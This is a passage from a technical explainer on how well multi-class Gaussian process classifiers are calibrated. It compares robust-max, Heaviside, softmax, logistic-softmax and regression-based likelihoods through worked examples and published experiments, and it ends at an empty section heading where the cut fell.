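The data term is a straight line in π_A, and its slope is positive because A has more labels, so it is largest at π_A = 1. The table compares it with the data term of a softmax model whose scores are known exactly. The first column gives π_A for robust-max and the class probability of A for the softmax.

| Probability | Robust-max data term | Softmax data term |
|---|---|---|
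| 0.5 | −4.00 | −0.69 |
| 0.6 | −3.84 | −0.67 |
| 0.8 | −3.52 | −0.78 |
| 0.9 | −3.36 | −0.98 |
| 1.0 | −3.20 | −∞ |

The softmax data term is 0.6 log p_A + 0.4 log p_B, which peaks at p_A = 0.6. Beyond that point, the term loses more on the B labels than it gains on the A labels. With robust-max, each equal increase in p_A adds a fixed amount for the twelve A labels and subtracts a smaller fixed amount for the eight B labels, so the total keeps rising until p_A reaches 1.

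The KL penalty counteracts this push. It would be infinite if q had no uncertainty about a score, so q can't reach π_A = 1 exactly. But q can get close with a penalty that is small compared with the gain in the data term. Suppose each score has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1. A Gaussian q with mean 1 for A, mean −1 for B and C, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for all three makes A the highest with a probability above 0.99. Its KL penalty is about 2.5. Compared with a q that has π_A = 0.6 and π_B = 0.4, this q improves the data term for the 20 labels by about 12.

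The penalty for being confident about the order of the scores in a region is roughly fixed, while the gain in the data term grows with the number of labels there. The prior therefore outweighs the data only where labels are scarce. If q could take any shape, the best compromise between the two terms would be the exact posterior, with its odds of 8 × 10¹³. A Gaussian q can be more confident than that posterior in some places and less confident in others. On one artificial dataset, Hensman and colleagues found it more confident overall than sampling.

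Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato (2017), in *Scalable Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification using Expectation Propagation*, identify the objective of variational inference as a likely cause of poor probabilities. It averages the logarithm of the likelihood over q, whereas the NLL of a prediction uses the logarithm of the averaged likelihood. The example shows how much this order can matter. If the data term were

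$$0.6\log \mathbb{E}_q[p(y=A \mid f)] + 0.4\log \mathbb{E}_q[p(y=B \mid f)]$$

its maximum would be at a π_A of about 0.6, even with robust-max.

Their explanation can't be complete for noise-free scores, however, because exact inference also gives A a probability of 0.9993 in this region. Exact inference multiplies the likelihoods of all 20 labels for each possible set of scores, then averages over those sets. The alternative objective averages separately for each label, as if every input had its own independent draw of the scores. That assumption would describe overlapping classes better, but a model with smooth, noise-free functions doesn't make it.

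### What epsilon can and cannot repair

Hensman and colleagues fixed ε at 0.001, though they note that one could also infer it from the data. GPflow uses the same default. It places a Beta prior, a distribution over values between 0 and 1, on ε, but does not train ε unless the user asks for it. Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato explain that ε can't be zero in variational inference, because the likelihood then becomes the Heaviside likelihood, whose logarithm is undefined whenever a label disagrees with the scores.

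Hernández-Lobato and colleagues instead learned ε, starting from a Beta(1, 9) prior with a mean of 0.1. They report that the prior's two parameters have little effect on the final model, as long as they are small and make it likely that most labels match the class with the highest score.

The value of ε sets the highest confidence a robust-max model can have. The table repeats the calculation for 12 A labels and 8 B labels with four fixed values of ε.

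| ε | Odds that A rather than B is highest | Stated probability of A | Expected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8 × 10¹³ | 0.9993 | 3.20 |
| 0.01 | 8 × 10⁹ | 0.993 | 2.29 |
| 0.1 | 6 × 10⁵ | 0.933 | 1.40 |
| 0.6 | 81 | 0.595 | 0.95 |

With ε = 0.6, the confidence is nearly right. A model that learned ε from many regions like this one would end up close to that value, because if 60% of the labels are random and a third of those are A by chance, 40% of all labels differ from A. But the NLL is 0.95, when 0.67 is attainable. The model assumes random labels are spread evenly over the classes, so it gives B and C about 0.2 each, although B's true probability is 0.4 and C never occurs.

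A single error rate works well for the problem that Hernández-Lobato and colleagues set out to solve. Suppose three classes don't overlap, but an annotator has replaced 3% of the labels with labels drawn uniformly at random from all three. Each input then has its correct label with probability 0.98 and each of the other two with probability 0.01, which are exactly the probabilities that robust-max gives with ε = 0.03. *Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification Made Conjugate* calls the likelihood "an excellent choice" for well-separated classes with a few outliers, but describes a gradual one as preferable for overlapping classes.

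Classes usually overlap more for some inputs than for others. Most photographs of cats are unmistakable, but a few blurred ones could show a cat or a fox. Suppose that half of all inputs lie in a clear region where every label is A, and the other half lie in an overlapping region where 60% of labels are A and 40% are B. Overall, 20% of the labels differ from the top class. With plenty of data, a robust-max model that learns a single ε for all inputs will learn ε = 0.3, because two thirds of the random labels differ from the top class.

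| Probabilities used | A in the clear region | A in the overlapping region | Expected NLL over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.6 | 0.34 |
| Robust-max, ε fixed at 0.001 | 0.9993 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| Robust-max, ε learned as 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Learning ε removes more than half of the NLL but leaves the model underconfident in one region and overconfident in the other. The yes-or-no variables for individual training points don't help with this. They can mark the B labels in the overlapping region as probable random draws, but they share one prior error rate, so a new input there gets the same ε as any other, no matter how many of its neighbours are marked.

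A top-label reliability diagram would not show the problem. The confidence is 0.8 on every input, and the overall accuracy is also 0.8 because the two errors cancel.

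## Does the Heaviside likelihood do the same, and what do the experiments show?

On its own, the Heaviside likelihood gives the class with the highest latent score a probability of exactly 1, which is even more extreme than robust-max. Researchers usually add random noise to the scores first so that intermediate probabilities are possible. In published comparisons on overlapping classes, Heaviside models have mostly given better probabilities than robust-max models. The two likelihoods are nearly identical, so most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers fitted the models.

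### The likelihood without noise

The Heaviside likelihood gives class k the probability

$$p(y = k \mid f) = \prod_{j \neq k} \Theta(f_k - f_j)$$

where Θ, the Heaviside step function, is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The product is 1 if class k has the highest score and 0 otherwise. This is the robust-max likelihood with ε = 0. Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato credit Kim and Ghahramani with introducing it to multi-class GP classification in 2006.

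With ε = 0, a training label has probability 0 unless its class has the highest score. The region from the last section has 12 A labels and 8 B labels. If the same class has the highest score throughout, at least 8 of these labels have probability 0, and so does the whole set of 20. The model can only fit the labels with functions that cross back and forth between neighbouring inputs, so that each label's class has the highest score at its own input. If two identical inputs have different labels, no functions can fit both.

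### With noise it becomes the multinomial probit

Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato allow for such contradictions by adding Gaussian noise to each class's score, drawn afresh for every input. The label is then the class with the highest noisy score. If only A and B are in contention, averaging over the noise gives A the probability

$$P(A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

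where the two variances are those of the noise on A and B, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With unit noise on both classes, a score gap of 0.36 gives Φ(0.36/√2) = Φ(0.255), or 0.60. Without noise, the same gap gives 1.

| Gap between the scores of A and B | Heaviside, no noise | Heaviside, unit noise | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
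| 3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With more than two classes, the average over the noise is

$$p(y = k \mid f) = \int \phi(u) \prod_{j \neq k} \Phi(u + f_k - f_j)\, du$$

for unit noise, where φ is the normal density and u is the noise on class k. This is the multinomial probit likelihood. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, it gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05, compared with 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for the softmax.

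The softmax has the same structure. Liu, Ong and colleagues (2019) explain in *Scalable Gaussian Process Classification with Additive Noise for Various Likelihoods* that it results from adding skewed noise from a Gumbel distribution instead of Gaussian noise. The noise therefore distinguishes the graded likelihoods from the all-or-nothing one.

This noise differs from the model's uncertainty about its scores, which shrinks as labels accumulate. Every new input gets its own noise, so even with no uncertainty about the scores, the model can still give A a probability of 0.60.

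It also handles the last section's mix of a clear region and an overlapping one, where robust-max with a learned ε gave A a probability of 0.8 in both. With unit noise, a score gap of 5 in the clear region gives A a probability of 0.9998, and a gap of 0.36 in the overlapping region gives it 0.60. The expected NLL is therefore close to the best possible value of 0.34.

### Why researchers turned to expectation propagation

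Variational inference can't use a pure Heaviside likelihood, because its logarithm is undefined whenever a label contradicts the scores. Every Gaussian q has this problem, since it gives some probability to every ordering of the scores.

Expectation propagation (EP) avoids the problem by averaging the likelihood itself, not its logarithm. It represents each label's effect on the scores by a Gaussian factor, and improves the factors as follows:

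1. Remove one label's factor from the current approximation.
2. Multiply what is left by the exact likelihood of that label.
3. Find the Gaussian with the same means and variances as the result.
4. Set the label's new factor so that it accounts for the change.
5. Repeat for all labels until the factors stop changing.

Suppose that after step 1, the scores of A and B are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is A. The Heaviside likelihood in step 2 rules out the half of the distribution in which B's score is higher. In the remaining half, A's score has a mean of 0.56, B's has a mean of −0.56, and both have a variance of 0.68. These values are then used in step 3. The calculation needs only the probability that A's score is higher, which is one half here, so its logarithm is well defined.

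Villacampa-Calvo, Zaldívar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-class Gaussian Process Classification with Noisy Inputs*, describe the difference in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. Variational inference minimises the divergence from the approximation q to the posterior, which is infinite if q gives any probability to scores that the posterior rules out. EP approximately minimises the divergence from the posterior to q, which stays finite in that case.

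EP relies on a set of update rules instead of maximising one objective. These rules are hard to implement in standard machine-learning software, so Villacampa-Calvo and colleagues chose variational inference for their own work. The updates can also be unstable, and Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato stabilised them by moving each factor only part of the way to its new value.

To make EP fast enough for large datasets, Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato also simplified the likelihood during training. They replaced the probability that one score exceeds all the others with the product of the pairwise probabilities. This can be fairly inaccurate. With three equally likely classes, the true probability is 1/3, but the product is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. For predictions, they evaluated the exact formula numerically.

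### Noise helps only if it is averaged before the logarithm

One could also add noise to a robust-max model and fit it by variational inference, since a small ε keeps the logarithm finite. Liu and colleagues found that the noise doesn't have the intended effect, because variational inference takes the logarithm before averaging over the noise.

The 20-label region shows why. Suppose C is out of contention, the noise has unit variance and the scores are known exactly. If the model averages over the noise first, the fit per label is

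$$0.6 \log P(A) + 0.4 \log P(B)$$

which is highest at a score gap of 0.36, where P(A) is 0.60. If the gap grows to 3.3, P(A) rises to 0.99 and the fit falls from −0.67 to about −1.84.

If the model takes the logarithm first, with ε = 0.001, the fit is instead a straight line in P(A), as in the last section. The same change in the gap improves the fit from −3.84 to −3.22. The noise is still in the model, but training can increase the gap until the noise has little effect.

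Training can also remove the noise directly. At a gap of 0.36, cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.01 raises P(A) from 0.60 to 0.99 and improves the fit by about the same amount. Liu and colleagues had hoped to learn the noise variance from the data, but they found that the variational objective is always highest when the variance is zero, so they concluded that the variance isn't a suitable parameter to learn this way.

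### Seven toy datasets

*Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification Made Conjugate*, whose robust-max result came up earlier, compares the likelihoods most directly. It uses seven artificial datasets, each with 500 points in three classes. Each class is a Gaussian cloud, and the variance increases across the datasets from 0, where the classes are sharply separated, to 1, where they are almost indistinguishable.

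On each dataset, they fitted four GP classifiers, with the softmax, logistic-softmax (a modified softmax that the paper introduces), robust-max and Heaviside likelihoods. They trained all four with variational inference, estimating the gradients by random sampling, and plotted the test error, NLL and expected calibration error against the variance.

With well-separated classes, the four models performed about equally well. As the overlap grew, robust-max had worse NLL and calibration error than the others. In the confidence histograms and reliability diagrams for a variance of 0.5, robust-max again gave only extreme probabilities and was badly calibrated, while the Heaviside model was about as accurate and as well calibrated as the softmax and logistic-softmax models.

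The appendix includes maps of the predicted probabilities, which show the same contrast. The robust-max model has very sharp boundaries between the classes and is highly confident even where the classes overlap. The other three models have soft boundaries and are less confident there.

The robust-max result is convincing because it fits the theory and the effect is large. Small differences among the other three models would mean little with so few points. In the three-class example used throughout, even a perfectly calibrated model had an average calibration error of about 0.024 on 1,000 predictions, equivalent to roughly 0.034 on 500.

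The Heaviside result is harder to explain. The two likelihoods differ only by a small ε, and the researchers used the same type of inference for both, so the Heaviside model should have been at least as extreme as robust-max. Variational inference shouldn't work with a pure Heaviside likelihood, because it would have to take the logarithm of zero. Random sampling doesn't remove this problem, and it adds another because a step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, which leaves no slope to follow.

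The paper and its appendix don't explain how the researchers dealt with either problem. They may have smoothed the step or averaged over noise before taking the logarithm. Either change would produce something close to a probit model, which would explain why the results resemble the softmax's. Until someone clarifies this, the toy experiment is good evidence against robust-max under variational inference but weak evidence for the Heaviside likelihood itself.

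### Five larger benchmarks

The same researchers then compared three complete methods on five real datasets with 58,000 to 581,000 points and 3 to 10 classes. They fitted the logistic-softmax model with their own variational method, the robust-max model with GPflow's, and the Heaviside model with Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato's EP method.

The Heaviside, logistic-softmax and robust-max models had similar test errors, with the Heaviside model's slightly lower on some datasets. The Heaviside model also had a slightly better negative log-likelihood than the logistic-softmax on most datasets, and the logistic-softmax did better than robust-max on four of the five. However, the Heaviside model took ten to a hundred times as long to train as the logistic-softmax.

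The exception was MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, where robust-max had a slightly better NLL than the logistic-softmax. The researchers attribute this to the digits being easy to tell apart. On Fashion-MNIST, which has the same number of images and classes but shows clothing, robust-max did worse than the logistic-softmax.

### Eight small datasets

Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato had already compared the two approaches in 2017, fitting a Heaviside model by EP and a robust-max model by variational inference. They used eight datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection often used to test machine-learning methods. To save computation, each method summarised every latent function by its values at "inducing points", whose number was 5%, 10% or 20% of the number of training examples.

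The table gives their results with the fewest inducing points, averaged over 20 repetitions. The test errors come from the supplement.

| Dataset | Classes | NLL, Heaviside with EP | NLL, robust-max with variational inference | Error, Heaviside | Error, robust-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 6 | 0.78 | 2.45 | 31% | 35% |
| New-thyroid | 3 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 4% | 3% |
| Satellite | 6 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 11% | 12% |
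| Svmguide2 | 3 | 0.63 | 1.03 | 20% | 19% |
| Vehicle | 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 17% | 17% |
| Vowel | 6 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 9% | 6% |
| Waveform | 3 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 15% | 17% |
| Wine | 3 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 3% | 4% |

The robust-max model has a much higher NLL than the Heaviside model on six datasets, although its error rate is never more than four percentage points higher. On Vowel, it makes fewer mistakes but still has a higher NLL. The two models perform about equally on New-thyroid and Wine, where both are right at least 96% of the time.

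Glass is the most extreme case. A model that gave each of the six classes a probability of 1/6 would have an NLL of 1.79. The robust-max model has a worse NLL, 2.45, even though it is right 65% of the time. With ε = 0.001, a robust-max model that was as confident as possible on every input would have an NLL of about 3.0 at this error rate. The actual NLL is close to that, so the model must have made many of its mistakes with very high confidence.

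Using more inducing points narrowed the gap on some datasets. With 20%, the robust-max model caught up with the Heaviside model on Vowel (0.15 against 0.16) and improved to 0.63 on Vehicle, where the Heaviside model reached 0.33. It remained far behind on Glass (2.30 against 0.75) and Waveform (0.80 against 0.37). A coarse approximation of the latent functions can therefore explain only part of the difference.

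The comparison also included an older EP method, which uses the exact Heaviside likelihood instead of the product of pairwise probabilities. Its NLL was similar to the new method's on most datasets and better on Glass, at 0.61. The Heaviside model's advantage therefore doesn't seem to come from the simplification.

### Digits and flight delays

On MNIST, the two approaches again performed similarly. The variational robust-max model had an error of 2.02% and an NLL of 0.069. A version of EP that needs less memory had an error of 2.08% and an NLL of 0.073. This agrees with the later finding that robust-max does well on these digits.

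Flight delays are much harder to predict. Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato used about 2.1 million flights within the United States from early 2008 and kept 10,000 for testing. The models used eight inputs, such as the departure time, the distance and the age of the aircraft, to predict whether a flight would be on time or more than five minutes late or early. Flights with the same inputs can easily have different outcomes, so the classes overlap heavily.

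The methods reached similar test errors, but the NLL of the variational robust-max model began to rise partway through training. Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato suspected that the variational objective caused this rise, for the reason given in the previous section.

To check this, they tracked two quantities on the test flights. The average of the logarithm, which training is designed to increase, kept improving, while the logarithm of the average, which determines the NLL, got worse. (One sentence in the supplement reverses the two, but only this reading fits the rising NLL and their conclusion.) In the 20-label region, a larger score gap likewise improves the first quantity and worsens the second.

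### The likelihood or the inference method?

Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato changed both the likelihood and the inference method between their two models, so their results can't directly show which change mattered. The five-benchmark comparison has the same problem because it also paired the Heaviside likelihood with EP and robust-max with variational inference.

The details of the 2017 experiment nevertheless suggest that the inference method caused the difference. All the models, including the robust-max one, had a parameter for noise on the latent scores. For any given scores and noise, robust-max with ε = 0.001 and the Heaviside likelihood give class probabilities that differ by at most 0.001. Such a small difference could hardly raise the NLL on Waveform from 0.36 to 0.89. However, EP averages over the noise before taking the logarithm, whereas variational inference takes the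 logarithm first and then averages.

This also answers an objection from the last section, where exact inference was just as overconfident as variational inference. That example had no noise on the scores. With noise, exact inference could give a probability of about 0.6 in the 20-label region, while variational inference would still push the probability towards 1.

Liu and colleagues also tested several likelihoods, using variational inference on 19 UCI datasets with between about 4,900 and 130,000 points each. The table shows the averages for the multi-class datasets. The first three models combined the Heaviside step with different amounts of Gaussian noise and a small error probability like robust-max's ε, which they learned from the data.

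| Likelihood | Noise variance | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 93.0% | 0.237 |
| Multinomial probit | 1 | 93.0% | 0.233 |
| Multinomial logit (approximate) | 2.897 | 93.0% | 0.235 |
| Softmax | Gumbel noise | 92.6% | 0.186 |

Adding Gaussian noise made almost no difference, as expected if the method takes the logarithm before averaging over the noise. The softmax had a clearly better NLL despite slightly lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its noise, which can vary between inputs. In their softmax method, the noise distribution for each training input also adapts to that input's label, which comes close to averaging over the noise before taking the logarithm. Their comparison supports the same explanation, although the shape of the noise also changed.

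They also found that fixing the error probability at a small value such as 0.001 gave a much worse NLL than learning it. On one two-class dataset, the NLL even rose during training. This agrees with the last section's calculations, in which learning ε lowered the NLL.

EP wasn't consistently better in these tests. With the step likelihood, Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato's software had an average multi-class NLL of 1.56, mainly because of the Nursery dataset, and 0.32 without it. On a dataset of two million flights, EP had the second-best NLL, behind Liu and colleagues' softmax model. They describe it as very competitive on almost all the datasets, but the software sometimes crashed, including in 4 of 10 runs on a mushroom dataset.

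None of these experiments fitted robust-max and Heaviside models with the same noise and EP method. That comparison should be possible, because Hernández-Lobato and colleagues originally fitted robust-max by EP in 2011. If the inference method is responsible, both models should give similar, graded probabilities.

### Noise in the inputs

Villacampa-Calvo and colleagues later applied robust-max models to inputs that contain measurement errors, such as the properties of gamma-ray sources recorded by a NASA telescope. A small input error matters most where the latent scores change quickly, so one of their methods increases each score's variance by the variance of the input error times the square of the score's slope. For example, if the input error has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the slope is 2, the method adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to the score.

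Training can't make this noise negligible by enlarging the scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies their slopes by ten, so the noise grows in proportion to the gaps between scores. The model can therefore remain uncertain near a class boundary, even under variational inference, provided the input error is known or well estimated. But the method adds no noise where the scores are flat, so it does little for regions where two classes are mixed evenly throughout.

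Villacampa-Calvo and colleagues report that GP classifiers that account for input errors have better test log-likelihoods than one that ignores them, at a similar error rate, on several UCI datasets, MNIST and the telescope data. A robust-max model's probabilities can therefore improve without a change of likelihood, though a better log-likelihood alone doesn't prove that they are calibrated.

In 2020, Villacampa-Calvo and Hernández-Lobato fitted multi-class GP classifiers using α-divergences, a family of measures that generalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This sometimes gave better results than either variational inference or EP, which is another sign that the choice of inference method matters.

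### Do Heaviside-based models "remain poorly calibrated"?

In March 2026, Williams and colleagues wrote that robust GP classifiers based on Heaviside likelihoods handle outliers better but "remain poorly calibrated". This seems to contradict the toy experiment, where the Heaviside model was about as well calibrated as the softmax, and it fits poorly with the EP method's good NLL results.

Much of the disagreement is about what "Heaviside likelihood" refers to. Williams and colleagues support their statement by citing the original robust-max paper from 2011 and the paper on noisy inputs. Both papers use robust-max models, which combine the Heaviside step with a fixed chance of a labelling error. The toy experiment and the 2017 results agree with the statement for robust-max under variational inference. They don't show that a Heaviside model with noise on its scores, fitted by EP, is also poorly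 calibrated.

Their own experiments don't settle the question, because they include neither a Heaviside nor a robust-max model. The experiments compare their new method with a Dirichlet-based GP classifier, two relatives of the softmax and a standard variational classifier. They also recreate the overlapping three-class toy data, but only to study settings of the new method and the Dirichlet-based one. Fitting a Heaviside model to the same data by EP and reporting its noise variance would test the claim directly.

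## Which other likelihoods miscalibrate, and in which direction?

Some likelihoods can produce any probability but still tend towards high or low confidence before training. Logistic-softmax tends towards low confidence. One-vs-each and Gaussian likelihoods tend towards high confidence, although training can reverse this. For methods that turn classification into regression, confidence depends on how extreme the targets are.

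### Confidence before any data

In the earlier test, Snell and Zemel drew five scores from a standard normal distribution 50,000 times and applied four likelihoods to them. The table defines each likelihood, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function and φ is the standard normal density. The last column shows a worked calculation for one typical draw, with scores 1.16, 0.50, 0, −0.50 and −1.16, the average values of five standard normal numbers sorted by size.

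| Likelihood | Value for class c | Confidence for the typical draw |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic-softmax | $\sigma(f_c) / \sum_j \sigma(f_j)$ | 0.30 |
| Softmax | $e^{f_c} / \sum_j e^{f_j}$ | 0.47 |
| One-vs-each | $\prod_{j \neq c} \sigma(f_c - f_j)$ | 0.68 |
| Gaussian | $\phi(1 - f_c) \prod_{j \neq c} \phi(-1 - f_j)$ | 0.71 |

The last two likelihoods don't sum to one over the classes, so each value is divided by the total to get a confidence. Logistic-softmax rarely gave a confidence above 0.4 over the 50,000 draws, and Snell and Zemel call it underconfident. They call the one-vs-each and Gaussian likelihoods, which often gave high confidence, overconfident. Robust-max would be more extreme, with a confidence near 1 on every draw.

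Researchers use these likelihoods mainly because they make inference easier. With a Gaussian likelihood, the posterior has an exact formula. Logistic-softmax and one-vs-each are built from logistic functions, so researchers can use Pólya-Gamma augmentation, which adds auxiliary random variables to the model. Given the values of these variables, the posterior of the scores is Gaussian.

One-vs-each approximates the softmax probability of a class by comparing the class with each rival and multiplying the results. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, its raw values are 0.64, 0.20 and 0.03. Dividing by their sum, 0.87, gives the top class 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the softmax. Snell and Zemel suggest that the confidence is high because multiplying the comparisons treats them as independent evidence, although they all involve the same top score. One-vs-each is a lower bound on the softmax, and Mucsányi,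 Da Costa and Hennig (2025) also point out in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* that training with such a bound doesn't give a normalised likelihood.

The Gaussian likelihood treats a label as K measurements, +1 for the true class and −1 for each of the others, with normal noise of variance 1. Normalizing over the classes cancels every term that doesn't depend on the class and leaves a softmax with all the scores doubled. For other noise variances, the scores are multiplied by 2 divided by the variance, so a variance of 2 would give exactly the standard softmax. This supports Snell and Zemel's caveat that the noise variance or the prior mean may partly compensate for a likelihood's bias.

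The test on random scores shows a likelihood's calibration before training, and training can move a flexible model a long way from that starting point. The Gaussian targets are +1 and −1, so in a region where every label is A, the scores of three classes approach 1, −1 and −1. With a noise variance of 1, the confidence then stays at about 0.96. Snell and Zemel compared the Gaussian, logistic-softmax and one-vs-each likelihoods on a small dataset of two flower measurements from three iris species. The Gaussian likelihood had the lowest ECE with up to 15 training examples per class, and one-vs-each had the lowest with more. In harder tests with five bird species and five photographs of each, the one-vs-each models were the best calibrated overall.

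### Why logistic-softmax is underconfident

The logistic function never exceeds 1, and it equals 0.5 at a score of 0. If four of five classes have a score of 0, the top class's probability can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{1 + 4 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

however high its own score is. With K classes, the limit is 2/(K + 1), or about 2% for a hundred classes. Logistic-softmax can reach high confidence only if the other scores are well below zero. With four scores at −5, for example, the limit rises to 0.97. The softmax has no such requirement because it depends only on the gaps between scores.

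Ke, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Logistic-softmax Likelihood in Bayesian Meta-learning for Few-shot Classification*, made the confidence adjustable by dividing every score by a temperature τ before applying the logistic function. They also proved that lowering all the scores by the same large amount turns logistic-softmax into the softmax. A shift of 5 is already enough for scores near zero:

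| Scores | Temperature | Logistic-softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.42, 0.35, 0.24 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 |
| −3, −4, −5 | 1 | 0.66, 0.25, 0.09 |
| −3, −4, −5 | 0.2 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 |

A lower temperature makes the model more confident when all the scores are negative. When several are positive, it can make the model less confident, as in the second row. Ke and colleagues show that as the temperature τ approaches zero, all classes with positive scores end up with equal probabilities. In many of their experiments, they therefore combined a temperature of 0.2 or 0.5 with a prior mean of −5 at test time.

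They tested the method on tasks with five classes and five training images per class. Some tasks used images of birds, some used images of everyday objects (from the mini-ImageNet dataset), and some tested on birds after training on everyday objects. The table gives the ECE.

| Model | Birds | Objects | Objects, then birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic-softmax, marginal likelihood | 0.371 | 0.277 | 0.220 |
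| Logistic-softmax, predictive likelihood | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| With temperature, marginal likelihood | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.007 |

The marginal likelihood objective measures how probable the model makes all the labels together, while the predictive likelihood objective measures how well it predicts new labels from the few training examples. In the first row, the model's accuracy on birds was about 75%. If all of the calibration error came from underconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 0.37, close to what we would expect from the test on random scores.

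Ke and colleagues credit the temperature for the drop in error from the first row to the third, but the second row shows that changing the objective had already removed most of the error. They also replaced random sampling with a faster approximation and tuned a temperature on validation data before measuring the ECE. The experiment shows that a logistic-softmax model can be well calibrated, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the likelihood.

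### Regression on the labels

A simpler approach is to code each class as 1 when it is the label and 0 otherwise, and fit these numbers by ordinary Gaussian process regression. Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018) explain in *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification* that this has a theoretical basis, because with unlimited data the function that minimises the squared error is the true class probability. For example, in a region where 60% of labels are A, the ones and zeros for A average 0.6.

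With limited data, the fitted values can fall below 0 or above 1, and they were badly calibrated in Milios and colleagues' experiments. The reliability diagrams tended to be S-shaped, which Milios and colleagues interpreted as underestimated class probabilities. In a two-class problem, such a curve means that the stated probabilities are too close to 0.5. For example, a stated 0.7 might go with an observed frequency of 0.85, and a stated 0.3 with 0.15.

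The Gaussian likelihood looked overconfident in Snell and Zemel's test and underconfident in Milios and colleagues' test. These results are compatible. Snell and Zemel applied the likelihood to random scores and normalised the result, which doubles the scores. Milios and colleagues used the fitted values, which regression pulls towards the prior mean when data are limited.

Platt scaling corrected the S-shape. It maps the fitted value f to σ(af + b). Milios and colleagues held out 20% of the training data to choose a and b.

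### The Dirichlet-based method

Milios and colleagues changed the regression targets to avoid that extra step. Their method treats each label as weak evidence about the class probabilities and represents that evidence with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors. Its K parameters, one per class, work like counts. The labelled class gets 1 + α, and every other class gets a small number α.

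A Dirichlet sample can be produced by drawing one positive number per class from a gamma distribution and dividing each by the sum. Milios and colleagues replace each gamma distribution with a log-normal one that has the same mean and variance. The logarithms are then Gaussian, so a label becomes K ordinary regression targets, each with its own noise variance. For a class with parameter a (either 1 + α or α), these are

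$$\text{variance} = \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{a}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{target} = \log a - \frac{\text{variance}}{2}$$

Regression gives an exact posterior for the K scores, and averaging the softmax over samples from it gives the class probabilities.

The parameter α determines how far apart the targets are. The table shows the targets for three values of α, with the noise variances in brackets. The last column shows the method's result for the earlier region with 12 A labels and 8 B labels, where the true probability of A is 0.6. For this column, we assume that the scores are nearly constant and that the prior is too weak to affect them.

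| α | Target if the label names the class | Target if it does not | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.23 (0.65) | −3.50 (2.40) | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | −0.33 (0.69) | −6.91 (4.62) | 0.65 |
| 0.001 | −0.35 (0.69) | −10.36 (6.91) | 0.66 |

A smaller α moves the targets apart, which raises the confidence, but it also makes the more distant target noisier, so that target has less influence. These two effects partly cancel, and the probability of A changes little. Robust-max, by contrast, gave A a probability of 0.9993 in this region.

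The marginal likelihood is not useful for choosing α because it tends to be higher for large values, which bring the targets closer together and make them easier for a zero-mean prior to fit. Milios and colleagues instead chose the value with the lowest NLL on the training data. They found no value that was best for every dataset.

In reliability diagrams for four two-class and three multi-class datasets, the Dirichlet-based method and a standard variational classifier were both well calibrated without later correction.

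### Smoothed targets and log-ratios

Williams and colleagues, whose criticism of Heaviside-based models came up in the last section, also turn classification into regression. Their method has four steps:

1. Replace the label with a smoothed probability vector, which gives the labelled class λ + (1 − λ)/K and every other class (1 − λ)/K.
2. Convert this vector into K − 1 unbounded numbers by taking logarithms of the ratios between its entries.
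3. Fit these numbers by exact GP regression, with the same noise variance for every label.
4. Convert samples from the posterior back into probabilities and average them.

They set the noise variance so that a noisy target would almost never be closer to another class's target than to its own. Unlike the Dirichlet-based method, their method needs no log-normal approximation, and it uses one fewer latent function.

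The smoothed vector has the same form as the robust-max probabilities, with ε = 1 − λ. But regression averages the targets of neighbouring inputs, so the model can still give intermediate probabilities. With 12 A labels and 8 B labels, the gap between the log-probabilities of A and B is 12/20 − 8/20, or one fifth, of the gap in a single target. The worked results for three classes, again with a weak prior, are:

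| λ | Labelled class's probability in the target | Probability of A in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.933 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.967 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.74 |
| 0.999 | 0.9993 | 0.83 |

As λ approaches 1, the gap in each target grows without limit, and so does a fifth of that gap. The model therefore becomes overconfident, although more slowly than robust-max. Because all the model's targets have the same noise variance, λ matters more here than α does in the Dirichlet-based method.

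Williams and colleagues found the same pattern on three-class toy data with increasing overlap. Under heavy overlap, λ = 0.9 gave the most stable calibration and the lowest error and NLL, while larger values tended to give overconfident predictions. Larger values worked better when the classes were well separated. On real data, they used validation to choose λ = 0.95 for a set of gamma-ray observations (87% accuracy) and λ = 0.999999 for Drive, a set of motor-fault measurements (99% accuracy).

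### How the methods compare on real data

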